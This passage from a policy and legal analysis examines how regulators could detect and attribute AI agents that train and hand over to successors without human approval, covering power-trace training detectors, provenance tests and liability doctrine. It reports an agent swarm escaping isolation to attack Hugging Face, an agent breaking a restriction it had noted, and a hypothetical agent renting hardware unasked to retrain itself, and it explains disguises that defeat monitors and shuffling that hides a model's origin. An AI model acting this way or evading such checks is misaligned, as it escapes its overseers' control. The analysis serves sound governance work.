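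If the employee sues over retaliation, they have to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This protection is fairly strong, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who starts training runs and sees that nobody approves them may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place for everyone.

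There is some reason to think insiders would report a violation. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. In it, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. But the signatories included chief executives, and signing a statement that one's employer supports takes less courage than reporting the employer.

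An activity-based rule applies in many places with few or no insiders. The home researcher works alone, so no colleague could notice a violation. At the university, a research assistant or the cluster's administrator might notice the ten-round loop, but SB 53 would not protect them for reporting it because their employer is not a frontier developer.

### Computing providers' records

If the university researcher rents processors, the provider knows who paid, how many processors she used and for how long. If foreign cloud providers also checked who their customers were, investigators might learn the name of a renter abroad. Until January 2025, an American executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

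A small loop is nowhere near a threshold of that kind. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹

operations in a day, and dividing by that number gives the work in processor-days.

| Work | Operations | H100-days |
|---|---|---|
| One night of the home researcher's loop | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.035 |
| Ten-round loop on V4-Flash | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 |
| Ten-round loop on LongCat-2.0 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 |
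| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 290,000 |
| SB 53 and the rescinded American reporting duty | 10²⁶ | 2.9 million |

The researcher could run the ten-round loop on V4-Flash about 1.3 million times before using 10²⁶ operations. One loop would use about 0.002% of the daily capacity of a provider with 100,000 H100s. A reporting threshold low enough to include it would also cover ordinary fine-tuning, and the provider's bill would not show who made the decisions.

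The provider's records are still useful once an investigator has a suspect. They can confirm that she rented eight processors on a particular night, which may support or contradict her account. The only comparable record available outside the home researcher's house is her electricity use, which would be the same for a graphics card as for a heater of the same power.

### Telling training from other work

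A provider or inspector could also measure what the processors are doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes between metering the amount of computation, classifying the kind of work, and verifying particular properties of the work without access to the customer's code or data. Enforcing a rule against unapproved succession requires evidence of a particular property, that no person approved the handovers. Four experiments published in 2026 tested the simpler question of whether a processor is training a model at all.

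This should work because training differs physically from inference (running a finished model). For the same text, training takes about three times as many operations, and so uses roughly three times as much energy. It also has a distinctive rhythm, because the processor periodically stops processing text to update the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari took once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 processor-hours on nine types of chip and included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, learned to distinguish training from the other workloads. It also recognised training on chips it had not learned from, including one in a laptop. The method could therefore work on a home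 researcher's graphics card, although few proposals would put monitoring equipment in private homes.

An operator can falsify readings that pass through the computer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia data-centre processor. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program had to sort recordings of models it had not processed before into training, inference and everything else.

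These two classifiers learn from labelled examples of training, whereas the monitor in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything different. The permitted work was inference and idling, again on one H200, with one small AI model of 168 million parameters. When short episodes of training interrupted the inference, the monitor typically raised an alarm within three seconds. If the recordings of permitted work it learns from are incomplete or falsified, it can miss training without any sign of trouble, so Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with work that the inspector knows to be training.

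In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in a whole data centre's power use, as a meter on its supply would record it. When thousands of processors train one model together, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. The study used simulated power data because measurements from real facilities are proprietary.

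| Study | What it measured | Training it recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine types of chip | 98.9% | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 97% of all recordings sorted correctly | Part of the 3% sorted wrongly |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200, 23.4 hours | 188 of 188 hidden episodes | 0.6% of five-second windows during text generation, 0.1% when idle |
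| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% | 1% of five-minute windows |

The rates in the table assume an operator who is not disguising the training, except in Kimpson's study, where the operator was hiding it among other work. All four studies also tested disguises. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, detection fell to between 43% and 87% against methods the classifier had not seen. In one hard case in Gargiulo and Kulp's study, detection was 48% to 88%, but an additional test raised it to at least 98%. The disguises in that study slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, the most successful disguise still failed to hide 87% of runs over a full day, and in small experiments it nearly doubled the compute needed. Such delays would be expensive for companies racing to finish a large model, but might not matter to a person with a small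 loop and no deadline.

Small false-alarm rates also add up across many processors. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate, an inspector monitoring 1,000 processors would get about 2,700 false alarms a day.

The data-centre method is the least suited to detecting small loops. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, every data centre runs four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, whether or not it is hiding a large run, and the detector is meant to ignore these jobs. The rhythm in the power draw also comes mainly from many processors working together, and on a single card it changed the draw by only about 0.4%. Kimpson and colleagues add that where an agreement permits some fine-tuning, the meter would detect it but would not show which job produced the signal or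 how large that job was.

All four studies rely on the distinction between training and inference, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as models gain more of their ability from computation during use. A training loop already mixes the two, because the agent runs as inference while it plans and judges each round. More importantly, none of these instruments can detect who made the decisions. If the university researcher tunes her model by hand, the processors do the same kind of work as in the ten-round loop, so a perfect training detector would flag both.

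### False alarms among a million jobs

Suppose someone built a detector for forbidden loops that was right 99% of the time, both for loops and for ordinary jobs. Suppose also that providers run a million fine-tuning jobs in a year and that 100 of them are forbidden loops. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has counted either. The detector would find 99 of the 100 loops. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900 jobs, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are correct is

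99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

or about one in a hundred.

For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary job in 10,000. The best false-alarm rate in the table above is ten times that, and it is for the easier task of telling training from an idle processor. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the flags to 98 real loops and 100 false alarms if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. But the errors might well be related, since an unusual but legal job could trigger both tests.

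Investigating every flag might be feasible. At two hours each, 10,098 flags would take about 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten inspectors. The greater burden would fall on the 9,999 people who did nothing wrong and would have to hand over their records. In the United States, police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to search a home computer. The Supreme Court described probable cause in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as "a fair probability" of finding evidence. A flag that is right about once in a hundred times would be hard to present as meeting that standard.

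The same detector's flags would be much more reliable if the regulator monitored only a short list of large developers. If five of ten monitored companies were running forbidden loops, 99% of the flags would be correct. Monitoring therefore works best for companies that a developer-based rule already identifies, and worst for the many people whom only an activity-based rule covers.

### Published papers, code and logs

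Much of what the public knows about AI systems training other AI systems comes from people who published their work. A regulator could read the PostTrainBench paper, for instance, and see that nobody had approved the training runs. Published code can let officials repeat an experiment and check how many rounds it runs without stopping. But a tool like Karpathy's shows only that such a process is possible, not who has used the tool or on which model.

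Published papers are weaker evidence of autonomous training once it becomes illegal. Researchers who want to obey the law would stop or ask for authorisation, and anyone who kept running training loops would have a reason not to publish. A ban could therefore reduce what the government knows about training loops in general, unless it required authorised projects to publish their results. Papers also tend to appear months after the experiments.

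Logs are the best evidence of what happened in a particular loop. A complete log contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning, each version of the training script, the scores and the times. Zheng and colleagues based their study on such records. Logs can also show that an agent had noted a restriction before breaking it, as the PostTrainBench agent had.

An inspector reviewing the ten-round loop would check the log for when each successor took over and for any message from a person just before. If the researcher approved a handover, the log might also show how long she spent on it. An approval two seconds after the scores appeared would suggest that she had not read them. An approval after ten minutes would be consistent with a proper review but would not prove one.

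An inspector needs a reason to ask for the logs and a way to tell whether they are complete. On rented hardware, the provider's billing records can help show whether anything is missing. If the log covers three hours of training and the bill covers seven, the researcher needs to explain the difference. A researcher who trains at home holds the only copy of the log, and an ordinary crash or a full disk could destroy it. A law could require people to keep logs for a fixed period, as SB 53 does with unredacted documents. A missing log would then be an offence in itself, but every hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight would have a duty to keep records.

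### Measuring autonomy

Even a large company with good logs has difficulty telling how autonomous its research is. The best-known attempt to measure this is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company used to estimate that Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026.

The result of this self-assessment depends on how the company divides up the work. Suppose a project has 100 equal tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If the company counts each of those 26 as two smaller tasks, Claude leads 52 out of 126, or 41%, although the work itself is the same. A regulator that wanted to compare companies would first have to set a common unit of work.

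Checking the ratings would be easier. If an outside evaluator rated a random sample of 300 tasks and the true share was 26%, the sampling error would be

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 300) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

so the evaluator's figure would usually fall within five points of the truth. This takes a few weeks of work at most, but it requires access to complete internal records, which no outsider can demand at present. The index also says little about succession. A company could report 26% while a person approved every new model, or while one small team let models replace each other without any approval.

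The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would give federal officials some access to figures of this kind. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in August 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists it as H.R. 10180. The bill concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests new models under agreements with their developers. According to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), each agreement to test a frontier system before release would have to let officials request information on how far AI had helped to develop it. That could include:

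- any measure of this that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business;
- an estimate of how far the developer used AI "without human review";
- the method behind the estimate.

The tests would also have to cover the system's ability to do AI research on its own. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how quickly people were handing this work to machines.

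The bill doesn't prohibit developers from doing anything and contains no penalties. Its only leverage is that officials could not sign a testing agreement without the disclosure clause. If a company refused the clause, the government could not test the model under such an agreement, which may hurt the government more than the company. The bill also ties disclosure to testing before release, so disclosure might never cover a model that a company kept for internal research. An earlier Senate proposal, S. 2938 of 2025, would go further in one respect by calling for a plan that covers automated AI development and includes proposals for continuous monitoring, according to the copy at Congress.wiki.

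The phrase "without human review" would also miss some loops. The university researcher reads the results of her ten-round loop at the end, which counts as review, but by then every successor has already trained the next. Counting the longest series of handovers with no human approval in between would capture this. The count would be zero for her hand tuning and her overnight search, and nine for the loop. A large company could calculate it for all its research if its logs recorded both the handovers and the approvals.

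## How a violation would be attributed

Suppose an investigator obtains the log of the ten-round loop, which shows that the loop ran and that no person approved any of the handovers. A prosecutor may also have to prove which base model the loop started from, who ran it, and what that person knew or intended. An expert can help identify the base model by statistically comparing the weights or outputs of two models. Identifying the person requires records that link them to the process, and a court has to infer their state of mind from what they read, wrote and did.

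### Comparing the weights of two models

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. The strongest tests use the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on developers filling a new network with random numbers before training. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning leaves each unit roughly as it was and in the same position. Two models with a common origin therefore have similar units in the same positions, while models with separate random starts do not, even if they were trained on identical data.

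In its faster form, the test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from each model.
2. Pair each unit in one layer with a unit in the other, so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, in which unit 1 goes with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
4. Calculate how often chance would produce an order at least that close, and combine the results from all layers.

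In a layer with only ten units, a random pairing would exactly match the original order about once in 3.6 million (10!) attempts. Real layers have so many units that a match by chance is practically impossible.

The result is a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much agreement between two unrelated models. It is exact if the training process treated all units alike, as the usual methods do. An investigator who links models whenever the p-value is below 0.01 will wrongly link one unrelated pair in 100, and can set a far stricter limit without missing many related pairs. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. They identified all 69 related pairs, each with a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not link them.

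The test still works after heavy retraining. One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The university researcher's fine-tune uses one billion tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a different weight test worked on descendants of Llama 2 that had received between 5 million and 500 billion tokens of further training. It also warns that several older methods partly measure whether two models learned from similar text, so they can fail to link a model to its ancestor after retraining on very different data.

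Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units after training. The model works as before, but the exact test no longer finds the match. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test, which pairs one model's units with the other's twice, using a different set of connections each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling doesn't defeat this test because both sets of connections have to be shuffled in the same way. Its p-values are not exact, but on the 141 unrelated model pairs they were spread out much as chance would predict. The test still worked after the researchers replaced a layer and retrained it from scratch.

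Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tried other ways to hide the link between two models. Their method compares the tables of numbers in which the models represent their vocabularies. Adding noise as large as the numbers themselves cut a small Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but the method still detected the link. When they replaced the whole table, the method could not detect the link after 1.64 billion tokens of retraining, but detected it clearly after 3.28 billion.

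These tests establish that two models are related, but not who copied whom. Both may descend from a third model, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method cannot reconstruct the family tree. Release dates will often show which developer did the copying.

### Comparing outputs

An investigator who can only send prompts to a model can still test whether it was derived from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test in which the investigator gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often the two produce the same next token. Since some agreement is coincidence, the investigator also compares the suspect with control models that are known not to be its parents. The investigator concludes that the suspect is derived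 from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.40 − 0.35) / √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 3,000) = 4.0

and chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100,000. When there are more controls, the method demands smaller p-values, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from chance at 5%.

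That 5% covers only bad luck in the choice of prompts. Two unrelated medical models may still agree unusually often because they learned from similar material. On benchmarks with more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it detected 80% to 90% of all real relationships. With more prompts, it found more true relationships but also more false ones. The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on their more varied benchmark, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. A defence lawyer would therefore ask how the prosecution's expert had picked the controls.

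*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, returning a set of models that, at a chosen level of confidence, includes every true relative. A prosecutor could use the set to rule models out. But a set containing both a Chinese model and an American one would not prove a breach of S. 321, Senator Hawley's bill against importing Chinese AI.

Heavy retraining weakens tests of a model's outputs more than tests of its weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of a single output token. In a trial, its test rejected about 12 of 165 true claims about a model's identity and accepted about 1,975 of 27,060 false ones, an error rate of about 7.3% for each. Establishing which model another was built on was harder. The test correctly placed one model built on DeepSeek V3 nearest to DeepSeek's own, but it placed an Nvidia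 model closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any version of Llama, although Nvidia had documented that it was built on Llama 3.3.

The two kinds of test can also give different results for a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent, while an output test may link it to the model it learned from. A statute that uses the word "derived" would have to specify whether the word covers distillation, because neither test can determine that.

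### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro

On July 4, 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. In it, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, from its competitor Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected upcycling, in which a developer copies a smaller model's weights into a larger one with many specialised parts and continues the training.

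Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, which help the model relate words to one another. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of its weights, a measure of how widely the numbers vary. Plotting these values across all the layers gives four curves for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

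Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the accusation had since disappeared from GitHub, and that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

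The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some code. Huawei did not deny this and said it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. But reusing the software that runs a model is common and does not show that anyone copied the weights.

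The 0.927 score for Pangu and Qwen is strong evidence only if unrelated models rarely score as high. Zhang and Goldstein report that HonestAGI's method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on a public benchmark. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports much weaker results for the method on 27 pairs of unrelated models. At least five pairs scored above 0.927, including Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model at 0.956. If the two papers calculate the score on the same scale, which is uncertain, nearly one in five unrelated pairs would look as suspicious as Pangu and Qwen. Chen, Shang and Liu were promoting a rival method, but the weakness they identify is plausible because the curves contain only one point per layer, and two curves that both rise smoothly through a model will correlate even if the models are unrelated.

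The correlation alone justifies an investigation but would be a poor basis for a conviction. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can get better evidence by running a test that gives p-values. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro in their comparisons under "models of unclear origin" and stressed that their method is not meant for making direct accusations. Huawei could also release versions saved in the first days of training. If the model was upcycled, the earliest versions would resemble Qwen most closely, whereas a model trained from scratch starts as random numbers.

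### Which rules need to identify the base model

Whether someone has violated S. 321 depends on where their model came from. If the Californian researcher says that she fine-tuned Google's Gemma, the government has to prove that her model came from DeepSeek's V4-Flash. If the government has her model file, a test of the weights should settle the question. Otherwise it has to rely on the model's outputs and any records of the download.

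A developer-based rule needs the same proof when its threshold counts the compute used to train the original model. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act raises this problem too, although it applies to anyone. Cursor's Composer 2 was a simple case because Cursor confirmed that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5. Even a perfect provenance test identifies only the base model, so a regulator still has to learn from the publisher how much compute went into training it.

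Sometimes a model's origin makes no legal difference. S. 321 would treat Pangu Pro the same way whether or not Huawei built it from Alibaba's Qwen, since both companies are Chinese. Under the European one-third rule, Huawei would probably be the provider even if it had started from Qwen. Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens. If the two models use similar compute per token, that is more than a third of Qwen's training compute unless Alibaba used over 39 trillion tokens, and leading models of the time used around 15 trillion.

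An activity-based rule against unapproved succession applies regardless of the base model. The prosecution has to prove that an AI system trained a successor and that the successor took over without approval. It does not have to prove which base model was used, much as it can prosecute a drunk driver without proving who built the car.

It does have to prove that the successor took over. If the log is incomplete, an expert might try to tell from the writing which model produced each part. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) shows that this is risky, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up the other's style. When a DeepSeek model took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's success at detecting the change fell from 0.97 to 0.72. A successor that reads its predecessor's log is in a similar position, and is probably harder to detect because the two models are nearly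 identical. One type of check wrongly flagged the claimed model as a different one in up to 100% of long conversations. Asking the claimed model to continue the same conversation and comparing the replies reduced false alarms to 5.6%.

A law could avoid the problem by requiring the agent software to record a digital fingerprint of the weights it loads in each round. Two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical, so the record would show in which round the software switched to a new model.

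### Finding the person or organisation

Anyone can download V4-Flash, so proving that a loop started from it does not identify who ran the loop. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that finding out can take days or months, even for the company whose agents are involved.

On July 16, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack that had taken place from July 11 to 13. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on July 20 that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. In the other incident, OpenAI learned only in August of a June intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal.

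In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim went public. OpenAI ran the agents and could examine its own records, whereas an outside investigator would have to start with the victim's records and a list of possible suspects. A training loop may also have no victim to report it. At 41 minutes a round, the university researcher's loop on V4-Flash could replace its agent about 245 times in a week.

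The responsible organisation was clear once OpenAI had matched the attack to its own test. Deciding which people were responsible is harder, because hundreds of agents took part and they were not instructed to attack Hugging Face. Different people designed the test and set up the isolation, and others may have been responsible for monitoring it.

For a small loop, the difficulty is usually connecting an account or a computer to a person. A computing provider's records name the account holder, but a colleague or someone who stole the password may have used the account. Several people may share a home computer. The instructions typed to the agent are often the best evidence, especially if they refer to a project that only one person was working on. If an agent rented the hardware by itself, there may be no such instructions.

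### What the person knew

American criminal laws usually require proof of a state of mind, and the outcome of many cases about agents depends on which state of mind the law requires. The rule against unapproved succession is one example.

If the offence requires knowledge, the prosecution must prove that the defendant was aware of the unapproved handovers. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed that a fact was very probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A researcher who switches off her agent's notifications because she suspects it is replacing itself might meet that standard, while one who never thought about it would not.

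Recklessness is easier to prove, because the defendant need only have ignored a known risk. Before the summer of 2026, a manager might honestly have believed that agents stay within their instructions, but a manager at an AI company would find that harder to claim after the reports on the Hugging Face attack.

Strict liability requires no proof of knowledge or carelessness. American courts accept it mainly for regulatory offences with light penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rodents had contaminated food in a company warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning but had the authority to make sure it was done. He was fined $250. Strict liability would be very hard to combine with prison terms of up to 20 years, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and would fit better with civil fines.

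### An agent that starts a loop nobody asked for

Suppose that on Friday evening a programmer at a software company tells an agent running on V4-Flash to make the company's coding assistant more accurate by Monday. Nobody asks the agent to train anything, but it uses the company's cloud account to rent eight H100s, fine-tunes its own model, and lets the fine-tuned model take over. By Monday it has completed ten rounds of fine-tuning, at a total cost of about $160.

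A court cannot convict the AI agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. That leaves four candidates to whom a violation could be attributed.

| Party | If the law requires knowledge | If recklessness is enough | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Liable only if she noticed the loop and let it continue | Liable if she knew that the agent might do this and ignored the risk | Liable if the law covers whoever starts an agent |
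| Employer | Liable if an employee knowingly let it continue as part of the job | Liable if managers ignored earlier incidents | Liable if the law covers whoever operates an agent |
| Agent's developer | Probably not liable for a run it knew nothing about | Liable if its tests had revealed the behaviour and it released the agent without safeguards | Liable if the law covers developers |
| Computing provider | Not liable | Rarely liable, since the job looks like ordinary fine-tuning | Liable only if the law names providers |

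The programmer has a good defence to a criminal charge because her instruction was ordinary and she was at home when the loop began. Her defence is weaker if she learns from a message on Saturday that round 4 has started and goes back to sleep. A statute should therefore cover a person who knowingly allows a loop to continue as well as one who starts it.

Her employer could have prevented the loop most easily. Each round costs about $16, so a rule that agents may not spend more than $50 without permission would have stopped it in the fourth round. The company could also have denied the agent the ability to rent hardware. The Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909) that a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work. An AI agent is not an employee, so this doctrine would not make the company liable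 if no person knew about the loop. Strict civil liability would cover that case and give the company a reason to set a spending limit.

The agent's developer knows more than any single customer about how often such things happen. Suppose an agent starts an unrequested loop in one session out of 1,000. To the programmer, a risk of 0.1% may seem negligible. Across 10,000 sessions, the chance of at least one loop is

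1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

so a developer that has measured the rate is practically certain that some customer will be affected. A criminal court might still ask for knowledge of a particular loop. But releasing the agent without a warning or a block could well be reckless. The case is weaker against DeepSeek, which published the weights but did not write the agent software, and a court might struggle to reach the company anyway.

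The computing provider has the best defence. It rented out processors for what looked like legal work, and no available monitoring would have revealed that nobody approved the rounds. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the terrorist group had used their services like anyone else. A provider that had ignored a specific warning about the account would have a weaker defence.

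In this case, the most defensible approach is to hold the employer civilly liable regardless of fault, and to impose criminal penalties on people who knew about the loop or recklessly ignored the risk. The home researcher is both user and operator, so she alone would bear this strict liability. A fine proportional to the size of her loop would be easier to justify than one designed for a company.

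### Registering agents

Liability is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent committed the violation. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a public register of AI agents. She compares it to company registration, which gives anyone who wants to sue a name and an address for serving legal papers. If a legislature made users or developers strictly liable for their agents, every agent would have to be publicly linked to a person or business responsible for it.

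The people and businesses that deal with an agent could enforce Hadfield's proposal. They would have to check that the agent's registration was valid, as employers check that a new employee may legally work in the country. If an agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, and nobody could lawfully do business with it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

In the weekend case, the cloud provider would have to check the registration before renting out the processors. Its records would link the job to the agent and the agent to the software company, so investigators could identify the company within minutes. They would still have to find out who gave the agent its instructions and what that person knew.

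The legislature would also have to decide whether a successor can use its predecessor's registration. If it can, an agent could change completely over ten rounds under one entry in the register. If each successor needs its own registration, an unattended loop would have to stop before the new model could rent anything, and the register would record the date of every handover. A company that updates its agents every week would then need a quick way to register them.

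Hadfield also considers making agents legal persons that can own property and be sued, as companies can. The agents would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. A company could try to avoid liability by assigning a dangerous training loop to an agent with little money. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the operator liable as well.

Registration works only when an agent deals with someone who checks. An agent could use its owner's password and pass for a human customer. The home researcher's agent trains a model she has already downloaded, on her own graphics card, so it doesn't need to deal with anyone. Hadfield's separate proposal to register advanced models has a similar gap. Commercial buyers would have to verify a model's registration, but Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to do the same.
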